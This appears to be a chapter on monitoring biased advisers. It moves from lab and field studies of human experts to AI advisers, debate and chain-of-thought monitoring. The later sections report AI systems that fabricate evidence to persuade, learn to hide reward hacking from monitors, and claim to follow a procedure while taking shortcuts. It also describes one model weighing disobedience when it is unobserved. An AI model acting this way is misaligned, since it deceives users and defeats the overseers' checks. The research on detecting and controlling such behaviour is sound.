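Sah and Loewenstein argue that biased advisers feel freer to be selfish when their clients can turn to a second adviser, because they may then treat the exchange as a business deal in which each side looks after itself. In the first experiment, advisers who knew about the second adviser were more willing to say that they had put their own earnings first, scoring 3.65 on a five-point scale against 2.83 for the others. In the second experiment, advisers whose clients got a free second opinion also rated exaggeration as less unethical.

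The main alternative explanation is that advisers exaggerate strategically. If the client will average the adviser's figure with a second one, a biased adviser has to exaggerate more to move the answer by the same amount. Sah and Loewenstein reject this explanation because advisers exaggerated least when the second opinion was cheap and accurate, which is when they had the most to counteract.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because no amount of exaggeration can offset the advice of a second adviser who knows the answer. Clients who bought the cheap, accurate second opinion gave the biased adviser's figure almost no weight. An adviser who slightly dislikes lying would stop once lying was unlikely to work, without needing an excuse beforehand or feeling shame afterwards.

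The number of advisers who exaggerated is better evidence that a second opinion makes them feel licensed to exaggerate. Advisers who already lie might tell bigger lies to counteract a second opinion, but that doesn't explain why honest advisers would start lying. In the first experiment, if the advisers who didn't exaggerate were right on average, the others exaggerated by about 209 dots when they didn't know about a second adviser and 220 when they did. Nearly all of the overall increase therefore came from more people exaggerating. In the second experiment the exaggerations also grew, from about 208 dots to 243 with a free second opinion and 274 with an optional one. Some advisers may have been counteracting the second opinion, but then the exaggerations should have been largest when it was certain to arrive, not when it was optional.

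The questionnaires are weaker evidence because advisers filled them in after sending their figures, so they may have been describing what they had done rather than what led them to do it. When the second opinion was optional, advisers' ethical ratings barely changed even though their advice got worse. In the last experiment, advisers felt equally responsible for the client whether or not there was a second adviser. A licence to be selfish still seems the most likely explanation for the results of the first two experiments.

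It is unclear how far these findings apply to doctors or brokers. The participants were strangers who communicated online for vouchers worth at most $10, and the second adviser was never biased. Professionals have more to gain from biased advice, but they also meet their clients and can lose their right to practise.

### Why a lie detector worked better than predicted

Samad and Rentschler tested Min and Ederer's prediction that a committed expert lies more as lie detection improves. Their game has the same odds as the share example. The sender sees a ball drawn from an urn of one red ball and two blue ones, then tells the receiver that it is red or blue. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. The sender commits beforehand to how often to tell the truth about each colour, and the receiver sees this rule, the message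 and any flag.

The 240 participants, all students at Utah State University, played 20 paid rounds in fixed roles. A quarter played without a lie detector, and the rest played with one that caught 25%, 50% or 75% of lies. In theory, senders should call 50% of blue balls red without a detector and 100% with one that catches half of lies. Samad and Rentschler found no meaningful change in lying.

The detector therefore kept its direct effect. If senders kept lying about half of the blue balls and never lied about red ones, a detector that caught half of the lies would raise correct guesses from 67% to 83% instead of leaving them unchanged.

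The receivers behaved roughly as the model assumes. More of them guessed red when everything they had seen made a red ball more likely. The prediction failed because the senders didn't use the extra credibility that the detector gave them.

Samad and Rentschler suggest that senders dislike lying, or are less sophisticated than the theory requires, or doubt that receivers will draw the right conclusions. If all senders disliked lying equally, the rate of lying wouldn't be constant, but a mixture of senders with stronger and weaker dislikes might produce a constant average rate.

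Senders may also think that lies are less convincing than they are. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia described three everyday conversations to 1,011 Americans, including one in which a car seller denies ever having carried a dog in the car. The participants thought the listener was 19 to 26 percentage points more likely to believe the speaker if the statement was true, even though the words were the same.

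The senders in Samad and Rentschler's game had to name a colour. Outside the laboratory they could have been vague, and in Min and Ederer's model vagueness makes a lie detector worthless. Senders in the *Deceptive Communication* experiment preferred misleading by evasion to lying directly, especially if they could tell part of the truth. A dislike of lying may therefore stop people from exploiting a detector when they must answer yes or no, but lead them to evade it by being vague when they can choose their words.

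Twenty rounds may also be too few to learn how to exploit a detector. A professional who makes the same pitch every day has more time to find out which claims go undetected. The experiment is good evidence that people don't adapt automatically, but much weaker evidence that they never would.

### Competition or fact-checking?

*Reducing misinformation on social media* (Rentschler and Samad, 2026), by the same two researchers, compares fact-checking with competition. Here the sender represents a news company and doesn't know the truth. The sender chooses how accurate a message will be, from 50%, which is free, to 100%, which costs $10. The receiver sees the message and its accuracy, then decides whether to endorse the message, as a reader might by sharing an article. The sender earns $10 from an endorsement. The receiver earns $10 for endorsing a true message and loses $10 for endorsing a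 false one.

In some sessions, two senders competed for a single endorsement. In others, a fact-checker deleted a quarter of false messages before the receiver saw them, and the sender had to pay for a new message. The 201 students each played 20 rounds.

| | Average accuracy chosen | Endorsed messages that were false |
|---|---|---|
| One sender | 74.3% | 24.8% |
| One sender, fact-checking | 75.4% | 18.5% |
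| Two senders | 81.1% | 17.6% |
| Two senders, fact-checking | 78.7% | 15.7% |

In theory, fact-checking should make a single sender less careful. Deleting false messages makes the remaining ones more likely to be true, so a receiver who used to insist on 70% accuracy should now accept 64%, and the sender should spend less on accuracy. In practice, receivers were about as demanding as before, and senders chose about the same accuracy. Most of the fall in false endorsements came from the deletions themselves. As with the lie detector, the direct effect remained because people didn't respond strategically.

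Competition changed what senders chose, as the theory predicts. At the average accuracy, a message cost $2.36 with one sender and $3.87 with two. Receivers were also less likely to endorse a message of any given accuracy when they had two to choose from.

Rentschler and Samad conclude that adding fact-checking to competition makes senders less careful. The evidence for this is shaky, because they report a p-value of 0.012 for the drop from 81.1% to 78.7% in the text, but 0.189 in the note to a graph. The combination still had the lowest share of false endorsements, although the share was not significantly lower than with either measure alone.

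Competition is also unusually likely to improve advice in this game. The senders don't prefer one answer to another, and receivers can see exactly how accurate each message is, so a sender can beat a rival only by being more accurate. If two biased experts competed for a client who couldn't judge their accuracy, they might try to sound more convincing instead.

### What people conclude when there is no warning

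The headlines in Pennycook and colleagues' experiments were fixed, so the small gain in credibility for false headlines without a warning came entirely from how the audience judged them. In the second experiment, with 1,568 Americans who said they would share political content online, the warnings did more good than harm overall. The researchers stamped "FALSE" on three quarters of the false headlines. The share of stamped headlines that people would consider passing on fell from 29.8% to 16.1%, while the share for unstamped false headlines rose to 36.2%. Across all false headlines, the average fell to about 21%.

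With effects of this size, warnings reduce the spread of false headlines only if checkers catch at least about a third of those headlines. Pennycook and colleagues doubt that real fact-checkers can keep up, since inventing a story is much quicker than disproving it. In 2017, Facebook took more than three days to label an article after fact-checkers had disputed it, according to a leaked email. But the one-third figure may be too pessimistic, because the researchers told participants that 75% of the headlines had been checked, and people who know that checks are rare should read less into a missing warning.

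When only false headlines carried stamps, 38.3% of participants wrongly said that the unstamped ones had passed a check. The share fell to 16.0% when the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on headlines that had passed. A decision-maker who misunderstands a monitor can therefore be worse off with it even if nobody changes their behavior in response.

The participants, recruited through an online work platform, made hypothetical decisions about sharing. Pennycook and colleagues cite evidence that such decisions correlate strongly with what people actually share on Twitter.

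### Stock analysts who lose a rival

Field studies have much higher stakes, but researchers rarely get to decide who faces a monitor. Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), in *Competition and Bias*, found a good substitute for assigning monitors: mergers between brokerage houses. Analysts at these houses tend to forecast companies' earnings too high because companies like optimism and can reward it with business. When two houses that cover the same company merge, they usually dismiss one of the two analysts. The company then has one fewer analyst, for reasons unrelated to its prospects.

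Hong and Kacperczyk studied 15 mergers of brokerage houses between 1984 and 2005, which affected 948 stocks. When Paine Webber bought Kidder Peabody at the end of 1994, for example, both houses covered 234 of the same stocks. The researchers compared each affected stock with similar ones in the year before and the year after the merger.

The affected stocks lost about one analyst each, and the average forecast became more optimistic by 0.15% of the share price. For a $50 share, that is an extra 7.5 cents of forecast earnings, on top of a typical exaggeration of about $1.35. The effect is small, but losing one analyst is also a small change for the large companies in the study's comparison sample, which had about 21 each. The effect was much stronger for stocks with five or fewer analysts. Analysts at other brokerage houses also became more optimistic, so the change didn't come from the merged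 houses keeping their more optimistic analyst.

A simple comparison of stocks with many and few analysts would have missed most of this effect, since it suggests that losing an analyst raises the exaggeration by at most 0.02% of the share price. The comparison is a poor test of competition because analysts prefer to cover companies they feel good about.

Hong and Kacperczyk offer two reasons why rivals restrain one another. The first is that a larger group of analysts is more likely to include an independent one, and once that analyst publishes bad news, the others have to follow. Their example is Meredith Whitney, a little-known analyst who warned in October 2007 that Citibank might go bankrupt. More than 20 analysts covered the bank, and others reported the bad news only after she had. The second reason is that a company has to win over every analyst to suppress bad news, which costs more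 when there are more of them.

The result appears to contradict Sah and Loewenstein's first two experiments, in which biased advisers gave worse advice when there was a second adviser, but the analysts' conditions are closer to those of the last experiment, where the possibility of repeat business removed the harm. Analysts publish their forecasts side by side, the company reports its actual earnings within a year or so, and the analysts then forecast again. The study is also more encouraging than Krishna and Morgan's model, in which a second expert adds nothing if they hear the first expert's advice before speaking and are biased in the same direction.

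### Rating agencies and politicians

Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), found that more competition made credit ratings worse. As Fitch grew into a serious third competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted company defaults less accurately.

The most likely reason for the difference is that companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them, so a third agency gives them another one to hire if they dislike a rating. Plants in Gujarat could similarly choose a lenient auditor before the trial there. Defaults are also rare and may come years after the rating, so an agency that gives generous ratings can keep its reputation for a long time. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the mergers, because Fitch did not grow at random and other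 things may have changed in the same industries at the same time.

*The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015) reports a randomised experiment on state legislators in nine US states during the 2012 election campaign. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent randomly chosen legislators letters warning that fact-checkers might expose false statements, which could damage their reputations and their chances of re-election. Legislators who received the letters were less likely than others to get a bad rating from fact-checkers or to have their accuracy questioned in public.

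The result for American state legislators supports the models in which the expert cannot commit and has something to lose when caught. It also fits the Italian trial by Mattozzi and colleagues, in which politicians made fewer incorrect statements after a published fact-check. But fact-checkers rarely examine state legislators, so the American result depends on a small number of cases. It also doesn't show that the legislators became more truthful, since they could have avoided bad ratings by saying less or being vaguer, as the Italian politicians did.

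## Do AI systems that give advice behave like the experts in these models?

The experts in the models know the facts, want a particular decision, and change their advice when a monitor makes different advice serve their interests better. An AI adviser fits this description only partly. A company builds it, a training process shapes what it says, and the same program talks to everyone who uses it. The value of a monitor depends on which of the three adapts to being monitored.

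### Whose bias is it?

Suppose an online store earns more on some products and instructs its shopping assistant, which is built on a language model, to favour them. The store, rather than the assistant, is then the expert. It has the broker's commercial motive, it can see what a fact-checker publishes, and it can rewrite the assistant's instructions in response.

Training can also make a system biased without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many replies, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. If the score measures sales or approval instead of the quality of the customer's decision, the system may acquire a bias that its developer doesn't know about. It then makes more sense to treat the system, rather than the developer, as the expert, and the developer becomes one of the people who need a monitor.

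In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of bias in a setting much like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor example. They used records of trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor and had to argue from a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played the juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's score depended almost entirely on how far that probability rose. When it faced a sceptical juror, the prosecutor invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six after 100 training steps.

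Honest techniques such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the score didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion. The tendency to invent facts carried over to role-plays about selling a house and giving nutrition advice, which were not part of the training.

In the persuasion model, a sceptical client gets more honest advice, because the expert has to admit more bad news to be believed. In this experiment, scepticism had the opposite effect. By the end of training, the prosecutor used invented evidence in 73% of trials if it had trained against a neutral juror, and in nearly all of them if it had trained against a sceptical one. The sceptical juror started at a 10% probability of convicting, and the prosecutor raised this by an average of 86 percentage points. If 10% was a reasonable starting point, a juror who understood how the prosecutor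 argued would have stayed near 10% on average. The sceptical juror didn't understand this, so the prosecutor could make a conviction more likely by inventing evidence.

The models also assume that an expert who lies knows the truth. When Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutor whether its own fabrications were accurate, it sometimes accepted them as true, and further training made this error more common. A fine can't deter an expert who doesn't know which statements will incur it. But ignorance explains only part of the problem, because training the prosecutor to recognise fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. The best results came from combining guidance on acceptable techniques, a few clean examples and penalties for misconduct.

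### Can an AI adviser commit?

Commitment requires that a rule binds the expert and that the client knows this. AI advisers have something like the first without the second.

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Once the developer fixes them, they determine how likely the system is to give each possible reply to each question. These probabilities act as a rule that the system can't abandon when it would gain by treating a particular customer differently. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) use a language model in place of the committed expert's reporting rule. They train it to gain as much as possible from its exchanges with a second model, which plays the person being persuaded.

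Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Truthful AI Advisors* that cheap talk describes AI advisers better, because they usually speak after seeing the facts and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify.

The second argument seems stronger for most users. In the persuasion model, the client's knowledge of the reporting rule limits the lying, but nobody can read a reporting rule off a list of weights. A client could ask thousands of questions with known answers and count the errors, but this works only if the system treats real questions the same way and the developer doesn't release a new version or change the hidden instructions in the meantime. Even in Cheng and You's training, the second model stays fixed while the first one learns, so the second never adjusts to changes in the rule.

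Still, an AI adviser may not need full commitment to cause the same problems as a committed expert. Min and Ederer's broker could neutralise any detector below the critical value even if the announced rule held only half the time. An AI adviser that follows its developer's published principles most of the time could do the same, provided something had tuned its behaviour to the detector.

### Language models in the fund broker's position

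Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models in the Crawford-Sobel game, the game the fund broker plays. In each trial, a model saw the state (a number between 0 and 1), its own bias and both sides' payoffs, and wrote one short message to a receiver who would then choose a number. The biases ranged from 0 to 0.12. Some instructions were neutral, some told the model to maximise its own payoff, and some stressed honesty. Four models, including GPT-4o, answered directly, while the other four, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

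The models wrote almost 40,000 messages. No client responded to them, but the researchers instead calculated how much a reader who had studied the messages could learn from them. The table shows what share of the uncertainty about the state the messages removed, with the scale divided into 20 equal parts. It leaves out one model that often ignored the required format.

| Bias | Most intervals possible in theory | Uncertainty removed in theory | Uncertainty removed by the language models |
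|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 53% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 22% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 18% | 82% |

The language models typically added their bias to the state and reported the sum, not an interval. With a bias of 0.12 and a state of 0.40, the message would be "0.52". They added the bias only once, whereas the fund broker has a reason to add 12 more points if the client subtracts 12. It made almost no difference whether the instructions stressed payoff or honesty.

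A reader who notices the pattern can subtract the bias and recover the state. Even a reader who takes "0.52" at face value has a loss of only 0.0144, compared with 0.035 in the two-interval equilibrium.

Kartik's expert with a lying cost of k = 1 also exaggerates by exactly the bias. A simpler explanation is that the AI models named the action that would give them the highest payoff if the receiver followed the message. Most messages were bare numbers, so it is hard to say whether "0.52" was a false report of the state or an open request for an action. A lie detector that treated the numbers as reports would flag nearly all of them, but it would not help a reader who had already learned to subtract the bias.

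The researchers also checked whether the models could have been vague in the way the theory predicts. They told each model how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, then looked for those intervals in its messages. Messages from the models without written reasoning never contained a correct interval. Correct intervals appeared in 84% to 99% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's messages, depending on the bias, and in 65% to 80% of GPT-5.5's. The models may have partly recalled these answers, since the formula is standard. When the researchers specified more intervals than any equilibrium has, only Gemini 3.5 Flash's messages contained the true intervals with any frequency (9% to 35%).

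In 29 of 32 comparisons, the hint left the model with a worse payoff. When the reader has learned to correct for the model's exaggeration, the model loses only the square of its bias, whereas speaking in intervals adds the reader's errors to that loss. So these models revealed a lot in a setting where vagueness didn't help them, which is weak evidence about what they would do if it did, or if a client were adjusting to them as they spoke. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

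An error in the study is also a warning for anyone who builds a monitor. The original program for reading the messages interpreted "Interval 7" as the number 7, so it reported that GPT-5.5 was using two intervals when most of the model's messages stated the correct seven. The program's output did not reveal the mistake, and the researchers found it only by checking the raw text.

### How much a self-interested adviser leaves for the user

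*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) gives the AI adviser full commitment. The state is a string of n bits. The user guesses every bit and earns a point for each correct guess. The adviser sees the string and wants the user to guess 1 as often as possible, whatever the true values are.

With one bit, where 1 means the share is good, this is the share broker's problem, and the client gains nothing from the advice. With more shares, the client can gain only if the shares are related.

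Suppose a broker offers four shares, A, B, C and D. In 12 of every 30 cases, only A is good. In the other 18, A is bad and exactly two of B, C and D are good, with six cases for each pair. Each share is good 40% of the time, so a client without advice refuses all four and makes an average of 2.4 right decisions out of four.

The broker can't sell all four at once. A client who buys A must think there is at least a 50% chance that only A is good. The expected number of good shares among B, C and D is then at most one, and the client would need it to be at least 1.5 to buy all three. But the broker can sell three shares every time with this rule:

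| Broker recommends | Cases where only A is good | Cases where A is bad | Client's right decisions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 4 | 4 (B and C are good) | 2.5 |
| A, B and D | 4 | 4 (B and D are good) | 2.5 |
| A, C and D | 4 | 4 (C and D are good) | 2.5 |
| B, C and D | 0 | 6 (two for each pair) | 3 |

The client's average rises to 2.6, the most the client can get from a broker who maximises sales. But the client may not get it, because the broker could also recommend B, C and D in 12 cases, including three where only A is good, and still sell three shares every time. The client's average would then fall back to 2.4.

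Yachbes and Tardos prove a general limit. If R₀ is the user's payoff from the prior (what the user knows before any advice), the user's payoff under an adviser's best scheme is at most

(n + R₀)/2.

In the example, this is 3.2. A user can always get at least half the bits right by guessing from the prior, so the limit is never more than 3/2 times R₀.

The proof starts from the conflict between the adviser and the user. Each time the adviser gets the user to guess 1 for a bit that is really 0, the user loses a point, so the two payoffs can't add up to more than n plus the average number of 1s in the string.

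Whatever the prior, the adviser can also draw a second string at random from it and show the user both strings without saying which is real. The user will then guess 1 wherever either string has a 1, because the chance of being right is at least 50%. The adviser's best scheme must earn at least as much as this one, which limits what is left for the user. In the example, the two-string scheme sells 2.56 shares per case and the combined payoff is at most 5.6, so the client gets at most 3.04. The general formula gives a slightly looser limit.

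The true limit may be lower than 3/2. The largest gain Yachbes and Tardos report is in an example with six bits, where the user's payoff rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a ratio of about 1.26.

The formula gives the midpoint between the payoff without advice and a perfect score, so a committed adviser who wants only 1s gives the user at most half of the benefit that an honest adviser would. A perfect monitor could recover the rest, which is at least half. The result doesn't raise the user's minimum payoff, though. The user's only protection is being able to ignore the advice, and a user who doesn't know the adviser's rule may not realise when to do that.

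### Checking a finished system and training on the verdict

A monitor can check a finished AI system's replies and warn the user or block the reply when something is wrong. The system's weights stay the same, so most of the monitor's value comes from the direct effect of these warnings and blocks, at least until the developer releases a new version. The developer can instead include the monitor's verdict in the training score, so that each flag changes how the system behaves later. The distinction matters less with a human broker, who learns from being caught in either case.

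A finished system can still change its behavior within a single task if it works out that someone may be watching. OpenAI has published an example from the written reasoning of a model that had been instructed not to use code. The model considered using code anyway because nobody might know, then noted that its actions would be visible and decided to obey. The uncommitted broker makes the same calculation about whether to lie, though one example doesn't show how common this is among AI systems.

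Written reasoning helps a monitor because it often contains the model's plans. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) looked for reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. In programming tasks, a second model that read the reasoning caught much more reward hacking than one that saw only actions and outputs. Including the monitor's verdict in the training score also helped when training pressure was light, but under heavier pressure models learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating.

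Google found a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by words associated with them, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

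If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. Anyone who judged the run by counting suspicious words would have thought the problem had more than halved.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the suspicious words stayed about as common throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty made them disappear. It is less clear that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, because reinforcement learning can increase shortcuts without such a penalty.

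This behaviour clearly resembles that of Min and Ederer's broker. Checking did not reduce the misconduct, and anyone who relied only on the expert's words ended up knowing less. The Italian politicians who moved towards unverifiable claims after a fact-check may be a closer match.

But the broker chose how often to lie and couldn't change the chance of being caught, whereas Google's training changed that chance. This undermines the usual remedy, a larger fine, because a fine can make up for a low chance of detection but not for a zero chance. A larger penalty for behaviour the monitor detects also pushes training harder towards behaviour the monitor can't detect.

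The model didn't have to understand any of this. Training favoured silent shortcuts because they escaped the penalty. The students in Samad and Rentschler's experiment would have had to work out that a weak lie detector made the lies it missed more credible, and they apparently didn't. A training process can find such an advantage by trial and error. Human experiments may therefore understate how well an AI adviser will adapt to a monitor if the monitor's verdicts are used to train the adviser.

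Other models might respond less strongly than Google's. Cheng (2026) notes in a series of forum posts, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their written reasoning.

Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Keeping a monitor's verdict out of training is hard in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic mistakenly exposed about 8% of its Claude Mythos model's written reasoning to the training score. The same error affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time.

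A log of an AI system's actions is more reliable evidence of what it did than its own account. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told six older models to open files one at a time, and under the standard instructions none of them did. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure ten times out of ten, then used a shortcut every time. Human raters who read only the models' text failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied, but the action logs immediately showed which ones they were. For an AI adviser, a log of the documents it opened before making a recommendation would show whether it had done the research it described, but not whether it had reported the findings fairly.

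## Can AI systems check one another's advice?

A user who doubts an AI adviser can ask another one the same question in seconds, at almost no cost. The second system may come from a company with different commercial interests, or it may be a copy of the first told to look for mistakes. In theory, two biased experts can deter each other from giving misleading advice, but the theory mostly assumes that the experts know the answer and think through each other's incentives. AI systems are often wrong without knowing it, and different systems tend to be wrong about the same things.

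### When the advisers' biases cancel out

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study a user who can consult several AI advisers, none of which shares the user's goals. As in Bayesian persuasion, each developer commits to a rule for how its adviser replies, and the user knows the rules. The user may know things that the advisers don't, and can talk with them for many rounds.

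The result depends on whether some weighted mix of the advisers' goals comes close to the user's own. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a in state y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be adviser i's payoff. The condition holds with error ε if there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

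Their example is a doctor who consults medical advisers, each backed by a drug maker. All else equal, every adviser prefers better treatment, but each also wants the doctor to prescribe its own maker's drug. Suppose there are two drugs, each right for half of patients. The doctor's payoff is 1 for the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. Each adviser gets the doctor's payoff, plus a bonus of 3 if the doctor prescribes its maker's drug. With a bonus this large, each adviser wants every patient to get its maker's drug. But the average of the two advisers' payoffs is the doctor's payoff plus 1.5, whichever drug the doctor chooses. The condition therefore holds exactly, with equal weights, c = −1.5 and ε = 0.

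If neither adviser reveals anything and the doctor prescribes X to everyone, the doctor is right half the time. X's adviser gets 3.5 on average and Y's gets 0.5. If Y's adviser instead reveals the right drug for each patient, the doctor is always right and prescribes each drug half the time. Y's adviser then gets 2.5 on average, so it is not an equilibrium for both advisers to stay silent.

The same reasoning rules out every other outcome in which the doctor makes avoidable mistakes. The two advisers' payoffs always add up to twice the doctor's payoff plus 3, so their total rises if either adviser reveals the truth. The doctor responds to the truth in the same way whichever adviser reveals it, so at least one of them would gain by revealing it.

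The biases cancel exactly only if every option has an adviser who gains from recommending it. If some patients need no drug, both advisers' bonuses still favour prescribing one, and no mix of their goals comes close enough to the doctor's for the guarantee to be useful. The doctor might still do well, because X's adviser would gain by exposing needless prescriptions of Y.

### How much the guarantee promises

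The basic theorem assumes that an adviser with exactly the user's goals could lead the user to the best action given everything the two of them know. Under this assumption, the user does at most 2ε worse in every equilibrium among the misaligned advisers than with the perfectly aligned one.

Another theorem requires the aligned adviser only to be able to give the user good estimates of what each action is worth. But the user must behave predictably, honestly reporting their current estimates in every round and then choosing at random, with better actions more likely. The user's knowledge must also be less useful to someone who already has the adviser's information than to someone who doesn't. The user's payoff then falls short of the best possible by 2ε, plus terms for the remaining estimation error and the random choice. These terms shrink very slowly. With two actions, the paper's formulas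 give about 60 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee, with 90% probability, estimates within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real conversations may settle much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The third theorem seems closest to how organisations buy software. The user tests all the advisers, picks the best one and ignores the others. The 2ε guarantee then holds without any assumption about what each party knows. If the chosen adviser fell short of this guarantee, at least one developer would gain by offering what a perfectly aligned adviser would offer and winning the user over.

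In all three cases, the developers have to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose payoffs add up to the judge's. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty. If each lawyer plans as though the judge will hear nobody else, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge convicts by default. The defence lawyer describes all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent, and the judge acquits them. The judge is right in two-thirds of cases, the same as if she had convicted everyone. AI developers who tune their advisers for customers with only one adviser could produce the same result.

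The researchers also tested whether a mix of AI advisers comes closer to a user's goals than any single adviser. To represent the user's goals, a language model told to judge like an ordinary person scored 1,000 ethical scenarios. A hundred rewordings of those instructions stood in for the advisers. The best mix had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. For films, where real viewers' average ratings represented the user, the reduction was 71% when the advisers' weights in the mix had to add up to 1. Mixes of nine language models also matched individual Americans' answers to opinion polls better than any one model did.

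This is weak support for the condition, because the condition limits the error for every action and state, while the tests measured average error. On films, a simple average of the advisers also did worse than the best single adviser. That matters less, because the theorems rely on the developers' incentives and the user never has to find the right weights. In simulated markets with up to six advisers, the user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and adding a second adviser usually brought a large gain.

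The condition could also arise by accident. If every developer tries to match the user's goals and their errors are random and independent, the errors average out. For a decision with two actions and two states, the paper's formula implies that 254 advisers are enough for a 95% chance that their average goal is within 0.1 of the user's for every combination of action and state. But if all the developers train on similar approval ratings and all their advisers learn to flatter, adding advisers won't remove that shared bias.

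### Debate as a second opinion

Another approach is to reward the second system for exposing the first. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a human judge decides which wins. Each system is rewarded only for winning. They hoped that honesty would be the best strategy because refuting a lie should be easier than defending one.

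Suppose an adviser overstates the total value of a fund's 1,024 holdings. A rival who knows the true figures asks for the totals of the two halves. At least one of these must be false if they add up to the claimed total. The rival challenges the false one and asks for the totals of its two halves, and so on. After ten challenges only one holding is left, and the judge can expose the lie by checking the price of that holding alone.

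*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a proof by Irving and his co-authors that a judge who can do only quick computations can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, if both sides in a debate argue as well as possible. A computer can solve these problems with a moderate amount of memory, though it may need an impractically long time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) extends this theory by counting how much of a debate the judge has to inspect, and finds that a few checks are enough even for complex questions.

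Later theory addresses two problems for the honest debater. The first is that it could need more computing power than anyone has. In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side needs only a moderate amount, and a dishonest opponent gains nothing from having vastly more. The second is that the honest side may know an argument is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step. In the fund example, the rival might know that the total is too high without knowing which half is wrong. In 2025, the same three researchers proposed a format in which one side breaks the argument into steps and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true, so it doesn't have to find the exact error. Their guarantee holds only if tiny changes in those estimates wouldn't change the conclusion.

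### Does debate help a weaker judge?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the debate version, a second copy of the strong model also examined the answer and could agree or disagree with it. The models had finished training, so this design measures the direct effect of adding a critic.

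Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the judge gained 14 to 16 points under the main instructions, on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from approving fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the judge gained nothing, and the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It is plausible that debate helps only when the critic is better at this than the judge, but five pairings are too few to establish that. The judge also checked the answer much less often once it had seen a critique, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence in itself. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing.

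Human judges also became more accurate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. After participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. A single AI consultant left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

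The comparison puts the consultant at a disadvantage because it had to defend the false statement in half of the sessions. Most users would compare debate with asking a good model for its honest opinion. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports no known published test with human judges in which debate or a similar method had outperformed asking a model directly.

Carro and colleagues got mixed results with weaker AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance. Groups of AI judges were no more accurate. When similar AI judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer yielded to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one.

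Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), some debaters used arguments that play on a known human bias. Judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies sided with these debaters in two of eight cases, while the other judges did so in 119 of 188, or 63%. Eight cases is a very small sample, but the pattern fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps only a judge who checks.

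### Training an adviser against a critic

If a monitor's verdict is part of the training score, a model can learn to hide its misconduct. An adviser can similarly learn to fool its judge, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a critic alongside the adviser can prevent this.

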